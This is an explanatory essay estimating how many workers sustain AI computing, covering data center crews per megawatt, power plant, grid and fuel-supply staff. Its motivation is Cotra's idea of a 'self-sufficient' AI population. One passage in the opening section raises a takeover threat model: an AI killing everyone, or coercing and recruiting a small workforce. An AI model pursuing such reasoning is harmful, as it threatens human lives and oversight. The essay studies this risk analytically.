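# How many people would it take to keep AI computing running?

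## What is being counted, and why does the number matter?

AI systems run on chips in data centers, which draw electricity from power plants through a grid. The chips wear out and need replacing. People operate, repair and supply the machinery at each of these points. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee tried to estimate how many people this takes. Cotra works at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra wanted to know how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee answered "Yeah."

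Neither Lee nor Cotra knew the number, so their agreement should not be read as two matching estimates. Earlier in the conversation, Lee had offered tens of millions for an imagined society in which AI directs willing people through cameras and earpieces. Shortly afterwards, thinking of the many jobs involved, from mines to telephone poles, he could not say whether the figure was millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra said outright that she did not know. She wanted a detailed map of the whole chain, showing the people, machines and power plants that an AI population of millions now requires, but neither of them had one.

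Nobody appears to have published a count of the whole chain since. The closest estimate covers only data centers. *The people challenge* (Ascierto, Brown and colleagues, 2021), a report from the data center certifier Uptime Institute, put the workforce that designs, builds and operates the world's data centers at about 2.0 million in 2019 and forecast nearly 2.3 million for 2025. That figure doesn't fit the present purpose because it includes every bank and retailer with its own server halls and leaves out power plants and chip factories. The totals given here are therefore original calculations from published inputs, and there is no independent count to check them against.

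The number matters mostly because of the point at which it would reach zero. Cotra (2026), in a January post titled *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population that has reached this point self-sufficient. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to repair and eventually replace their own infrastructure, and then expand it by mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips, and putting up buildings and power stations. If an AI could in principle run a power plant through robots, but people still run the plants and nobody has built the robots, the population is not self-sufficient.

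Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. A headcount would give them both something to track in the meantime. Cotra expects the weaker milestones, defined by how many people are still needed and how skilled they must be, to be more directly relevant to policy than the final one. AI Impacts points out that an AI would be taking a risk if it killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain. But an AI that needs a thousand people is in a different position from one that needs a million, because a thousand is few enough to coerce or recruit.

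The count also depends on what "needs" means. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first moment at which machines in a sector can produce anything without people, however slowly. Agriculture has not reached adequacy, because tractors would sit idle without people. Similarly, keeping a data center partly running would take fewer staff than keeping it at normal output. The count here starts from normal staffing at normal output, largely because that is what employers record.

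### Measuring an AI population in megawatts

An "AI population of millions" is hard to pin down because the count depends on what one takes a worker to be. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two methods. One starts with 19 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and divides them by the number GPT-5 would use to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. Estimates of that number run from 800,000 to 8 million, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million, with very wide uncertainty. Whether the count is 2.4 million or 24 million, the hardware, the buildings and the electricians who look after them are the same.

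So it makes more sense to count the machinery. An AI population's compute base is the data centers and chips it runs on, and the convenient measure of its size is the power it draws. The relevant figure is the facility load, which is all the power a site takes from its supply. This includes power for cooling, which *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) notes is needed on top of what the chips use. Engineers give facility load in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts large AI data centers at tens to hundreds of megawatts per site.

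The common unit for people is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one full-time worker or several part-time workers who add up to one. Ascierto and colleagues use a 40-hour week and count a half-time role at each of two data centers as one position. Dividing the FTEs in one part of the chain by the megawatts they serve gives a staffing coefficient. Multiplying that coefficient by the facility load of another compute base gives an estimate of the people it needs from that part of the chain. Most of the calculations in the following sections take this form.

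Coefficients are easy to misuse, as two published estimates for construction show. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, allows about 5 person-years of skilled-trade labor for each megawatt of new data center and 6 for each megawatt of new generation. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil, reports an estimate by the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation that one 100 MW AI data center would generate about 12,560 jobs during construction and deployment, or 126 per megawatt.

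That is 25 times the CSIS figure, but the two may be compatible. The Brazilian estimate, commissioned by Scala Data Centers and Norgás, comes from an input–output model, a table of what each industry buys from the others, so it includes jobs at suppliers as well as on the site. It also counts jobs regardless of how long they last, whereas a person-year is a fixed amount of work. The same study estimates that the finished data center would sustain about 1,860 permanent jobs, or 18.6 per megawatt. That total may also include jobs at suppliers, so the number of people working in the building could be smaller.

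Before we can add person-years to a standing workforce, we have to spread them over the life of what was built. If we assume, for illustration, that a data center lasts twenty years, 5 person-years of construction per megawatt averages out to a quarter of an FTE per megawatt, as long as each building is replaced when it wears out.

### One post, about five people

Some jobs in the chain, such as those in a control room, exist because somebody has to be present, whatever the amount of work. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers 40 of them, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes 4.2 full-time workers, before allowing for illness and holidays.

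Soon, a scheduling company, estimates in *How many people does your coverage actually take?* that covering one post around the clock realistically takes 5 to 6 people. In its calculation for the United States, a year of continuous cover is 8,766 hours. An employee starts with 261 weekdays and loses 10 to public holidays, 2.9 to sickness and 3 to training, which leaves 245.1 days, or 1,961 hours. The post therefore needs 4.47 employees, which rounds up to five. This figure is somewhat low because American law requires no paid vacation, so the calculation allows for none. With fifteen days of vacation, it rises to about 4.8. Soon's figure for France is 6.15.

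The method is standard, though a vendor's page is a weak source for it. APCO International's *Estimate Staffing Needed for Coverage Positions*, a worksheet for emergency call centers, divides the hours that need cover by the hours an employee is actually available. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, does the same for data centers after adding the hours for maintenance. Since rounds and alarms rarely fill a whole shift, he suggests giving the shift crew some of the maintenance, which reduces the number of staff needed.

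For sites that must not fail, Van Loo recommends having at least one or two qualified operators present at all hours. Mission Critical's *Revealing the myth of single person continuous shift coverage* argues for two, because nobody can safely switch high-power equipment or work in a confined space alone. Filling two posts at 4.47 people each takes about nine people, which is 0.9 per megawatt at a 10 MW site and 0.03 at a 300 MW site. A larger site will need a larger crew, so the real coefficient falls by less than thirtyfold. It still falls, so a coefficient from a small data center will overstate the needs of a large one.

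Round-the-clock staffing is also partly a choice. Van Loo describes a working data center with no shift crew, where technicians came in two or three days a week and security guards called them if an alarm went off. He disapproves because an automated building may correct one fault, but faults often cascade until a person has to step in. But he is writing for businesses for which an outage is very expensive. An operator that could tolerate an occasional outage in a data hall would need fewer people.

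### Three workforces

The people a compute base depends on fall into three groups, best distinguished by how long the machines would keep running without each.

The operating workforce runs and repairs what already exists. It includes data center technicians, power plant crews, grid line workers and the people who deliver fuel. If these people vanished, the effects would appear within days to months. Some sites would go down with the first cascade of faults, while others would keep running for a while on spare equipment.

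The replacement workforce makes and installs new chips, machines and buildings as the old ones wear out. If it disappeared, nothing would change on the first day. Servers would keep failing at their usual rate, but no new ones would arrive, so the compute base would shrink over years. The workers who produce chips are spread across a long sequence of firms, and output grows only as fast as the slowest step allows. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips and, according to Epoch AI, send most of the designs to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

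The third group, the supporting workforce, is everyone who keeps the first two supplied, whether with materials and services or with food, housing and care. The limits of this group are hard to define. Clara Collier, who conducted the Asterisk interview, told Cotra and Lee that she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably take over the long tail of upstream jobs. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whom to count today. Much of the gap between an answer in the thousands and one in the tens of millions depends on how many of these supporting workers one counts.

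For most of the supporting workforce, the delay is longer than for the other two groups. A steelworks or a technical college could close without affecting the data centers for a long time, because existing stocks, equipment and trained workers would keep them running. Food is an exception, because power plant operators who cannot eat will stop coming to work within days. The workers who supply food are therefore needed as urgently as the operating workforce, even though they work far from the machines.

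Economists who study data centers use a similar division for a different purpose. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) separates construction jobs, which come early and are largely temporary, from the fewer, longer-lasting jobs in operations, and distinguishes both from jobs at suppliers and jobs created when workers spend their wages. In such studies, economists estimate how much employment a data center brings to a region. They may therefore count jobs at a new restaurant near the site, which aren't needed to run the chips. In more careful models, they also subtract workers who moved from another job, even though those workers are just as necessary to keep the machines running. Their figures are useful for estimating how many people AI computing requires, but they don't give that number directly.

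### A share of the refinery, or all of it

Suppose a town uses 1% of the fuel from a refinery that employs 600 people. How many refinery workers does the town need?

One answer is six. This is the proportional share, the fraction of an industry's workforce equal to the fraction of its output one uses. The other answer is close to 600, because six people cannot run 1% of a refinery. Somebody has to watch the furnaces and maintain the pumps whether the plant supplies one town or a hundred. An industry's minimum scale is the smallest workforce that can run it, however little of its output anyone wants.

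Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The share measures how much of the world's labor AI now absorbs. Cotra's question about how many people could drop dead is about minimum scale, because the refinery would still need its crew even if its other customers were gone. The gap between the two answers grows as the chain gets longer. With ten such plants in a row, each selling 1% of its output to the town, the share is 60 people and the minimum is up to 6,000. The answers converge only when a compute base is large enough to use most of what each plant can make.

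Minimum scale is much harder to measure than the other quantity. In *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post, dnhkng argues that links in the chip supply chain collapse below a certain size instead of shrinking. According to the post, chip factories make a profit above roughly 80% of capacity, break even around 70% and become unsustainable below 50 to 60%. A firm that makes specialty chemicals for chips also sells to carmakers and medical device companies, and it would close the product line if those customers disappeared. But a factory that loses money at 40% of capacity can still make chips if its owner accepts the loss, so these profit thresholds are little help in estimating the smallest crew that could physically keep one open.

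The town also doesn't need that particular refinery. The smallest one anywhere that makes the right fuel would do, and it might have far fewer than 600 workers. How much this helps depends on how many alternatives an industry offers. There are no alternatives for the machines that print the most advanced chips because, as dnhkng points out, a single company, ASML, makes them all, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers.

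## How many people run the data centers?

*How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (Rumage, 2026) describes the main roles inside a data center. Technicians install servers, keep them cabled and powered, and trace the fault when one stops responding. Critical facilities engineers look after the switchgear, backup batteries, generators and chillers. An operations manager supervises the staff and hires outside contractors. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) adds the guards who watch the site around the clock and the logistics workers who receive shipments and order parts. Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which runs several of the largest AI sites.

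It is hard to find out how many such people there are per megawatt. Published figures for sites of similar size differ more than tenfold, mostly because they count different things.

### Ordinary data centers

Virginia is the best place to start. It has the world's largest data center market, and the state legislature's auditor, JLARC, had access to employment data from companies that claim a state tax exemption. Industry representatives interviewed for JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) put a typical 250,000-square-foot building at about 50 full-time workers. Roughly half are contractors, such as electricians, pipefitters and guards, who work there full-time. Virginia has around 340 data center buildings, which together need about 5,050 MW. If each had 50 workers, the total would be 17,000:

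17,000 workers ÷ 5,050 MW ≈ 3.4 workers per MW

This estimate is probably too high, because Virginia's data centers total about 63 million square feet and the average building is only about 185,000. At one worker per 5,000 square feet, the same ratio as 50 per typical building, they would employ 12,600 people, or 2.5 per MW. JLARC's estimate is lower still, at just over 8,000 full-time jobs in fiscal year 2023, including contractors. That is 1.6 per MW, or perhaps 1.7 after allowing for job growth, since the load figure is a forecast for 2024 and the industry was adding more than 800 jobs a year.

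Neighboring buildings may share a crew, which could explain the gap. The 340 buildings stand on about 150 sites, so 8,000 workers comes to about 53 per site. The figure of 50 also matches the number of new jobs a data center normally has to create to qualify for Virginia's exemption, which about 90% of the industry uses. That may be a coincidence, but the exemption gives companies a reason to reach 50 whether or not the building needs that many workers.

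Floor area is only a rough guide to the number of workers. The Missouri Governor's Office announced up to 100 jobs for a Meta data center of nearly a million square feet in Kansas City, about half of JLARC's ratio of jobs to floor area. Construction Owners, a trade publication, reported 100 permanent jobs for a 250,000-square-foot Google building in Minnesota, twice JLARC's ratio.

A second statewide figure comes from Georgia, where a University of Georgia study by Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, put the number of people working in data centers at 1,873. Two other figures from the study are better known, but neither is a count of data center staff. State auditors first announced 5,471 operations jobs, as GPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported. That total includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where data center workers spend their wages. The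 auditors then cut the figure to 1,641 in a revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). The lower figure is the 30% of the total that Justice and Shepherd attributed to a tax exemption.

The estimate of 1,873 workers works out to about 30 for each of Georgia's 63 active data centers. Justice and Shepherd note that nobody has published a verified figure for the state's data center load, so the exact number of workers per MW can't be calculated. They report that the Atlanta market absorbed 728 MW of capacity in 2024. If all of it was running by 2025, Georgia had at most 2.6 workers per MW, because older sites add to the load. The 1,873 is also a projection from floor area, power rating and type of facility, so it is weaker evidence than a payroll count.

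### AI campuses

The biggest AI sites are much larger than any site in these averages. The flagship campus of Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's data center program, is in Abilene, Texas. Its planned size is eight buildings and 1.2 GW, according to a construction trade report by Raffetto.

The lowest staffing figure for Abilene is 57 jobs, which a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) described as a guaranteed minimum. Dividing 57 by 1,200 MW gives 0.05 workers per MW, but the guarantee probably covered less than 1,200 MW. It became public in January 2025, when construction had begun on only the first two buildings, which Built In's *Crusoe Enters $3.4B Joint Venture to Build AI Data Center in Texas* (2024) put at 206 MW. If the guarantee covered only those buildings, the ratio is 0.28 workers per MW.

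Later figures suggest this is the better reading. The developer Crusoe and the landowner Lancium must create 357 jobs under their tax agreement, according to Best of AI's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025), a digest of a Business Insider article. That is 0.30 jobs per MW over the full 1.2 GW. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body, expected at least 50 jobs per building, which comes to at least 400 jobs for eight buildings, or 0.33 per MW.

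Oracle's numbers are much higher. Pitcock gives a figure of "more than a thousand per site" once operating, or over 0.83 per MW at Abilene. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) claimed nearly 1,700 on-site jobs for Abilene and a planned 600 MW expansion nearby combined, or 0.94 per MW. That forecast is already out of date because Microsoft has since acquired the expansion site (Epoch AI, *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, 2026).

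Oracle claimed more than 1,600 permanent on-site jobs for its ten-building, 3.7-million-square-foot campus in Shackelford County, Texas, but did not give its power capacity. If the site has as much power per square foot as Abilene, it would have about 1.1 GW and 1.4 workers per MW. JLARC's ratio of workers to floor area would give 740 people, less than half of Oracle's figure.

Google's campus in Kansas City is at the low end. Rumage reports 200 permanent jobs and 500 MW, or 0.4 jobs per MW. Axios' *Google confirms $10B Project Mica in KC* (2026) also gives 500 MW as the campus's maximum need but notes that project materials mention nearly 700 MW of supply, which would lower the ratio to 0.29. The figure of 200 jobs is uncertain, because Axios reported two weeks after Rumage's article that permanent job counts were not yet available.

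| Site | Workers | MW | Workers per MW | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | 57 | 206 | 0.28 | Guaranteed minimum, if it covers this phase only |
| Google, Kansas City | 200 | 500–700 | 0.29–0.40 | Forecast in the press |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | 400 | 1,200 | 0.33 | City development body's minimum |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | over 1,000 | 1,200 | over 0.83 | Oracle's general figure per site |
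| Shackelford County | over 1,600 | about 1,100 (assumed) | about 1.4 | Oracle's forecast |
| Virginia, all data centers | over 8,000 | 5,050 | 1.6 | State auditor's estimate |

The campus rows use planned capacity, while the Virginia row uses expected peak load. A campus that draws less than its planned capacity has more workers per megawatt used, so the campus coefficients are somewhat too low compared with Virginia's.

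### Why the figures disagree

A developer whose tax break depends on creating a certain number of jobs has a strong reason to promise a number it is sure to exceed. Abilene's agreement, for example, could cut Crusoe's property tax by 85%. A company that wants a community to welcome its data center has an incentive to forecast a high number, and Pitcock wrote his article to persuade readers that these sites bring jobs.

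Local officials who support a project have the same incentive. Axios' *Kansas City's largest data center project gets $100B green light* (2025) describes a vote at which one commissioner objected that data centers create few permanent jobs. The port authority's chief executive said at the same meeting that each building could employ more than 200 people, including contracted guards and trade workers.

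Estimates also differ because they count different people as staff. For Virginia, a model commissioned by JLARC put direct operations jobs at 4,400 a year, excluding contractors, while JLARC's figure of 8,000 includes them. Microsoft employed 325 people across its Texas data centers, according to a report it published in 2024, and expected to have 791 employees and contractors there by the end of 2026. Some of that increase must come from new buildings, but some comes from including contractors in the count.

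A count can miss tenants' technicians in the same way. Many data centers are owned by one company and filled with the computers of others, who send their own technicians. At Abilene, Crusoe and Lancium are obligated to provide the 357 jobs, and it isn't clear that Oracle's technicians count toward that number.

Remote staff are even harder to count. A company can monitor many sites from one operations center, and the engineers there may not appear in any campus's job figures even though the machines depend on them. None of the published counts allows a good estimate of how many there are.

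Other problems inflate the figures. Crusoe's list of jobs at Abilene includes turbine plant operators, and Oracle's plans for Shackelford County and Doña Ana County in New Mexico include on-site gas-fired power plants. If Oracle's figure of 1,600 includes the people who run those plants, adding a separate power plant workforce would count them twice.

Partly built sites can make the number of staff per MW look too low or too high. The Development Corporation of Abilene expected 100 skilled jobs from the first phase alone, which is about 0.5 per MW when divided by that phase's 206 MW but only 0.08 when divided by the finished campus's power. But a new site may need its guards and managers before most of its servers arrive, so its first-year headcount could look high for the power it draws.

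### Why large sites need fewer workers per megawatt

According to Rumage, an average data center of 2 to 5 MW has about 30 permanent workers, or 6 to 15 per MW. Virginia's data center buildings average about 15 MW and have 1.6 workers per MW, based on JLARC's estimate of total jobs. Most figures for the AI campuses are below 1 worker per MW. The ratio falls partly because every site has to fill some posts around the clock, whatever its load, and larger sites spread those posts over more megawatts.

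Power density probably matters more. Virginia's data centers draw about 80 watts per square foot, while the Abilene site is planned to draw about 300. At JLARC's ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet, Abilene's 4 million square feet would have 800 workers. For 1,200 MW, that is 0.67 workers per MW, roughly a quarter of the 2.5 that the same ratio gives for Virginia.

The ratio may not hold in such a dense building. Abilene's first buildings pipe liquid directly to the chips, and the extra plumbing may mean more work per square foot. Repair work also grows with the number of servers, since a campus with twice as many identical machines will have about twice as many failures. The coefficient should therefore level off as campuses grow, rather than fall toward zero.

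### A check from local employment records

All the figures so far come from companies, officials or models built on what companies report. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a summary of research by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, uses government employment records instead. Bahar and Wright linked data on about 1,500 American data centers, and on 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled, to county employment and wages from 2003 to 2024. They compared places that got a data center with places where the project was canceled. Data centers tend to go where employment is already growing, so a comparison with ordinary counties would overstate how many jobs they add.

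In places that got their first large data center, data processing employment rose by 56% over the following decade. The estimates imply roughly 100 to 200 jobs for a typical county, depending on the type of facility.

A figure of 100 to 200 jobs fits the middle of the range reasonably well. It would correspond to a load of roughly 60 to 125 MW at 1.6 workers per MW, or 140 to 290 MW at 0.7. Those are believable sizes for a large data center or a small cluster, although the Brookings summary includes no capacities.

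The match is only approximate, however. The estimate measures growth in a county over ten years, so it can include later data centers as well as the first. It can also miss contracted guards and electricians, whose employers belong to other industries. The records end in 2024, so they contain almost nothing about gigawatt campuses. They are good reason to doubt a claim of thousands of permanent jobs at an ordinary data center, but they can't show whether Abilene will employ 400 people or 1,000.

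### Choosing a coefficient

For large AI campuses, 0.3 workers per MW is a sensible low value. The local commitments at Abilene and the lower reading of Google's Kansas City figures are all close to this. Dividing 57 jobs by the capacity of the whole Abilene campus gives 0.05 workers per MW, which is too low to use because the 57 jobs are a legal minimum, probably for only two of the eight buildings.

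The central value is 0.7 people per megawatt, or 700 per gigawatt. JLARC's floor-area ratio gives 0.67 at Abilene. The development corporation counts 400 jobs there. If that count leaves out contractors, and contractors are half the crew as in Virginia, the total is 800, which also gives 0.67. Both estimates rely on JLARC, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Oracle's figure of 1,000 per site is a little higher, which may be because the company has a reason to round up.

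The high value, 1.6 people per MW, is based on JLARC's estimate for all of Virginia. It is slightly above the figure for Shackelford County, so it is generous for a modern campus and leaves some room for remote staff. A 1 GW campus would then have a crew of 300 to 1,600 people.

These values don't apply to small sites. For a data center of around 15 MW, 1.6 to 3.4 workers per MW is more realistic. At 2 to 5 MW, the figure of about 30 workers per site is a better guide than any per-MW ratio.

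### The fiber links

A data center that loses its outside connection may keep computing, but its users can't reach it, so people have to repair the fiber-optic cables and watch the network. There is very little evidence on how many people each site needs for this work. In the Brookings study, county telecommunications employment rose by 43% after the first large data center opened. The gains were concentrated in counties with campuses built by cloud and AI companies, which need high-capacity fiber and network operations centers. There was no such gain in counties where landlords rent data center space to many tenants. But the increase doesn't show how many telecom workers maintain a single campus's cables.

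Another way to estimate the network staff is to count the posts to fill. Suppose a 1 GW campus needs two people on duty at all hours to make repairs and two more to watch the network. At 4.47 employees per post, those four posts take about 18 people. Other crews maintain the cables far beyond the campus, so it seems reasonable to allow 50 people per gigawatt, or 0.05 per MW. This figure is an assumption and covers only the campus's share of networks that also carry other traffic. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would add less to the total than the difference between the low and central values for the data center crew.

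## How many people keep electricity flowing to them?

Besides a data center's own crew, the operating workforce includes the people who run power plants, supply their fuel and maintain the power lines. For a large campus on the public grid, these people probably outnumber the data center's crew by nearly two to one, though hardly any of them work only for that campus. These counts exclude the people who build new plants and transformers, who belong to the replacement workforce.

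### Staff at the power plants

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the most recent headcounts for American power plants in June 2026. At the end of 2025, private employers had 37,202 workers in nuclear generation, 16,928 in solar, 15,049 in wind, 8,030 in hydropower and 74,900 at plants that burn fossil fuels. The American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) lists the matching capacities. A plant's capacity is the most power it can produce, so dividing workers by capacity gives a coefficient for the plant, not yet for the data center it supplies.

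These headcounts are too low because they omit public employers, such as city utilities and federal dams. The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) lists 192,000 workers in utility generation, compared with 161,100 in the bureau's private total. The department says in one place that its figure excludes plants that utilities don't own, and in another that it includes all large generators regardless of owner. The second description is more plausible, because a count without the independent plants would be unlikely to exceed the private total by a fifth. Adding a fifth to the bureau's numbers is therefore a reasonable correction for most plants.

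Nuclear plants need the most people. The private count gives 0.36 workers per MW. The Department of Energy press release *President Trump’s Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* describes 2,300 additional nuclear workers as 4% growth, which implies about 60,000 in total, or 0.57 per MW. That total includes contractors and equipment makers. A reasonable figure is 0.5, closer to the higher one, because guards and maintenance contractors are part of a reactor's normal staff.

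The bureau doesn't separate coal from gas, and fossil fuel plants as a group have 0.095 workers per MW. Coal plants need more people because they have to unload and crush their fuel and dispose of the ash. If we assume they need three times as many per MW as gas plants, the private count splits into 0.06 for gas and 0.19 for coal, or 0.08 and 0.23 after adding a fifth. With a factor of five, the last two figures would change from 0.08 to 0.06 for gas and from 0.23 to 0.29 for coal.

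Counting only private-sector workers gives a figure of 0.08 for hydropower, which is far too low because government bodies own most of the capacity. If private companies run about a quarter of it, the real figure is about 0.3.

Wind and solar both come to about 0.1. According to the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the Department of Energy counted 125,000 wind jobs in 2022 and the bureau only 8,000, partly because the bureau's industry categories are older than the technology. But the department also counts people who build wind farms and make turbines, so 0.1 is the better value for running wind farms, though it may be a little low.

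| Technology | Private-sector workers per MW of capacity | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Hydropower | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Coal | 0.19 (assumed split) | 0.23 |
| Solar | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Wind | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Gas | 0.06 (assumed split) | 0.08 |

Multiplying the values in the last column by national capacity gives about 206,000 workers, 7% more than the department's figure of 192,000. The values may therefore be slightly high, but they can't all be far off.

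### From capacity to steady supply

AI chips run day and night, but no power plant produces at full capacity all year. A plant's capacity factor is its output over a year divided by what it would have produced at full power. North American Clean Energy's *Renewables Were 26% of U.S. Electrical Generation and 36% of Installed Capacity*, a release based on federal data, gives 2025 capacity factors of 91.0% for nuclear and 48.7% for coal. American wind farms generated 464,391 gigawatt-hours that year, which is 33% of what their 162,378 MW of capacity could have produced in the year's 8,760 hours. The same calculation gives 20% for large solar farms and 28% for hydropower.

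The release's figure for gas, 58.4%, can't apply to every gas plant. At that rate, the country's 573,452 MW of gas capacity would have produced 65% of its electricity, but the other sources just mentioned already account for 59%. The figure probably describes combined-cycle plants, which use their exhaust heat to generate more power. The average for all gas plants is at most 37%, because many run only when demand is high.

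To supply 1 GW on average, a nuclear fleet needs 1 ÷ 0.91, or 1.1 GW of capacity. But a reactor produces no power while its operators refuel it, so a campus also needs a reserve, which could be another reactor, a gas plant or a connection to the grid.

Solar needs much more capacity. At a 20% capacity factor, supplying a constant 1 GW takes 5 GW of panels before any losses. Suppose the panels carry the load directly for eight hours a day and batteries carry it for the other sixteen. The batteries have to hold at least 16 gigawatt-hours, and if they lose 15% of the energy stored in them, the panels have to produce about 12% more, which raises the requirement to 5.6 GW. That is enough only on an average day. For cloudy weeks in winter, the operator would need still more panels and batteries, or a gas plant on standby. A site in a sunny desert would need fewer panels than the national average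 suggests.

A nuclear plant needs five times as many workers as a solar farm per megawatt of capacity, but per megawatt of average output, nuclear needs 0.55 workers and solar 0.5. Coal needs 0.47 and wind 0.3. The solar figure is probably too high for a single large farm, because the bureau's count covers many small establishments, averaging 6.3 jobs each, and some of those jobs are likely to be in offices. Even so, a solar-powered campus would need more than a few workers.

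### The people who supply the fuel

The size of a plant's crew depends mostly on its capacity, while the number of people who supply its fuel depends on how much electricity it generates. The US Environmental Protection Agency's method for estimating power sector employment also uses separate factors for capacity and generation (EPA 2023).

The Department of Energy counts 405,000 workers extracting oil, gas, coal and nuclear fuel, almost all of them in fossil fuels. American wells and mines produce fossil fuel with a heat content of roughly 3,000 GW, averaged over a year. This is a rounded assumption, not one of the department's figures. That works out to 135 workers per GW of heat.

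A combined-cycle gas plant turns about half of its fuel's heat into electricity, so 1 GW of output takes 2 GW of heat and 270 extraction workers. The department also counts 57,800 workers on oil and gas pipelines, or about 21 per GW of heat, which adds roughly 40 people. The total is about 310 workers per GW of electricity, or 0.31 per MW. Smaller turbines that don't reuse their exhaust heat are only about 35% efficient, so they burn more gas for the same output and need 0.45 workers per MW.

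Both figures are several times the number of people who work at the gas plant itself. They may be too high, because they are based on the assumption that extracting a unit of heat takes as much labor for gas as for oil or coal. Gas may take less, since much American drilling is for oil and some gas comes up with it. If gas takes half the average labor, the fuel coefficient for a combined-cycle plant is about 0.18.

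It seems better to count the people who drill new gas wells in the operating workforce, even though their work could be seen as replacement. Output from a shale well falls steeply in its first few years, so the gas supply would soon start to shrink without new drilling.

Coal plants are about 33% efficient, so 1 GW of electricity takes 3 GW of heat and about 410 miners. Most of the coal then travels by rail. The department counts 123,000 jobs moving energy commodities by truck, rail, air and water, and says 16% of energy transport jobs are in rail. If all of the roughly 20,000 rail workers hauled coal to American power plants, they would add about 210 people per GW. Some of them move other fuels, so 0.5 workers per MW is a reasonable round figure for mining and transport combined.

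American employment figures leave out most of the workers who supply the country's uranium, because nearly all of it is imported. A 1 GW reactor uses the equivalent of about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year. If each worker, averaged over mining, enrichment and making fuel rods, accounts for 2 tonnes a year, the reactor needs about 100 fuel workers, or 0.1 per MW. The true number could easily be half or double that, but the total would hardly change because the plant's own staff is much larger.

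The department's full count for fuels is much higher than 405,000. An earlier edition, the Department of Energy's *USEER 2025* (2025), puts it at 1,054,400 people in 2024. That includes work on motor fuels, such as refining oil and making ethanol from corn. Gas plants don't need this work directly, but the drillers and truck drivers who supply them need diesel, so the people who make motor fuels belong in the supporting workforce.

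### A share of the grid, or all of it

Two reasonable ways to count the people who run the grid give totals that differ more than fiftyfold for a 1 GW campus in Texas.

One is the proportional share. The Department of Energy puts 457,000 utility workers in transmission and distribution, but this includes companies that deliver gas to homes. The growth figures in the department's press release imply that electricity accounts for a little over three-quarters of all transmission and distribution jobs. Applying that ratio to the 457,000 leaves about 350,000 for electricity. Wind supplied 10.3% of American electricity in 2025, so total generation was about 4.5 million gigawatt-hours, an average of 515 GW:

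350,000 workers ÷ 515,000 MW ≈ 0.68 workers per MW

Dividing the 192,000 power plant workers by the same load gives 0.37 workers per megawatt. A campus that draws 1 GW from the grid therefore accounts for about 680 grid workers and 370 plant workers.

The figure of 680 is too high for a data center, because many grid workers maintain the low-voltage lines, poles and meters that serve houses and shops. A gigawatt campus connects directly to the high-voltage network and uses none of that equipment. If only one grid worker in five works on high-voltage lines and in control rooms, which is a guess, the campus's share is about 140 people. However, the figure also leaves out the contractors utilities hire for a lot of line work. The department counts 555,000 construction workers in transmission, distribution and storage. If a fifth of them spend their time maintaining electric lines, the coefficient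 rises from 0.68 to 0.9.

The alternative is to count everyone who works on the regional grid, because the whole grid can fail together. Its generators spin in sync, and supply has to match demand from second to second. When a large plant shuts down suddenly, the other generators slow down slightly. If they slow down too much, more plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the failure can spread across the region. Operators prevent this by keeping reserves and cutting off some customers, which requires staff in the control rooms and at enough power plants.

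Abilene is connected to the grid that an organization called ERCOT runs for most of Texas. Average demand on that grid is roughly 55 GW. At the national ratios of workers per gigawatt, that corresponds to about 37,000 grid workers and 20,000 power plant workers, or 57,000 people, compared with 1,050 for the 1 GW share.

The higher number, 57,000, is the workforce of the system that the campus uses today, and it overstates what the campus needs. A broken line in a Dallas suburb doesn't bring down the high-voltage network, so the campus doesn't need the people who would repair it. With only a fifth of the grid workers, the total falls to about 28,000. Operators could also split the region into smaller pieces and run a few power plants for the campus alone, so the smallest workforce that could supply the same gigawatt is much lower than 57,000. The proportional share is still the figure to add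 to the data center crew.

### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid most of the grid by building a power plant next to the data center. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites with a combined planned load of more than 9 GW. At least three will use on-site gas, largely to avoid a long wait for a grid connection. The sites in Shackelford County (2.0 GW) and Doña Ana County (2.2 GW) are planned to run on gas microgrids, which are small local networks with their own generators. The Abilene site has both gas turbines and a grid connection. A site in Milam County, Texas, will have on-site power of an unknown type, and the other three will use the grid.

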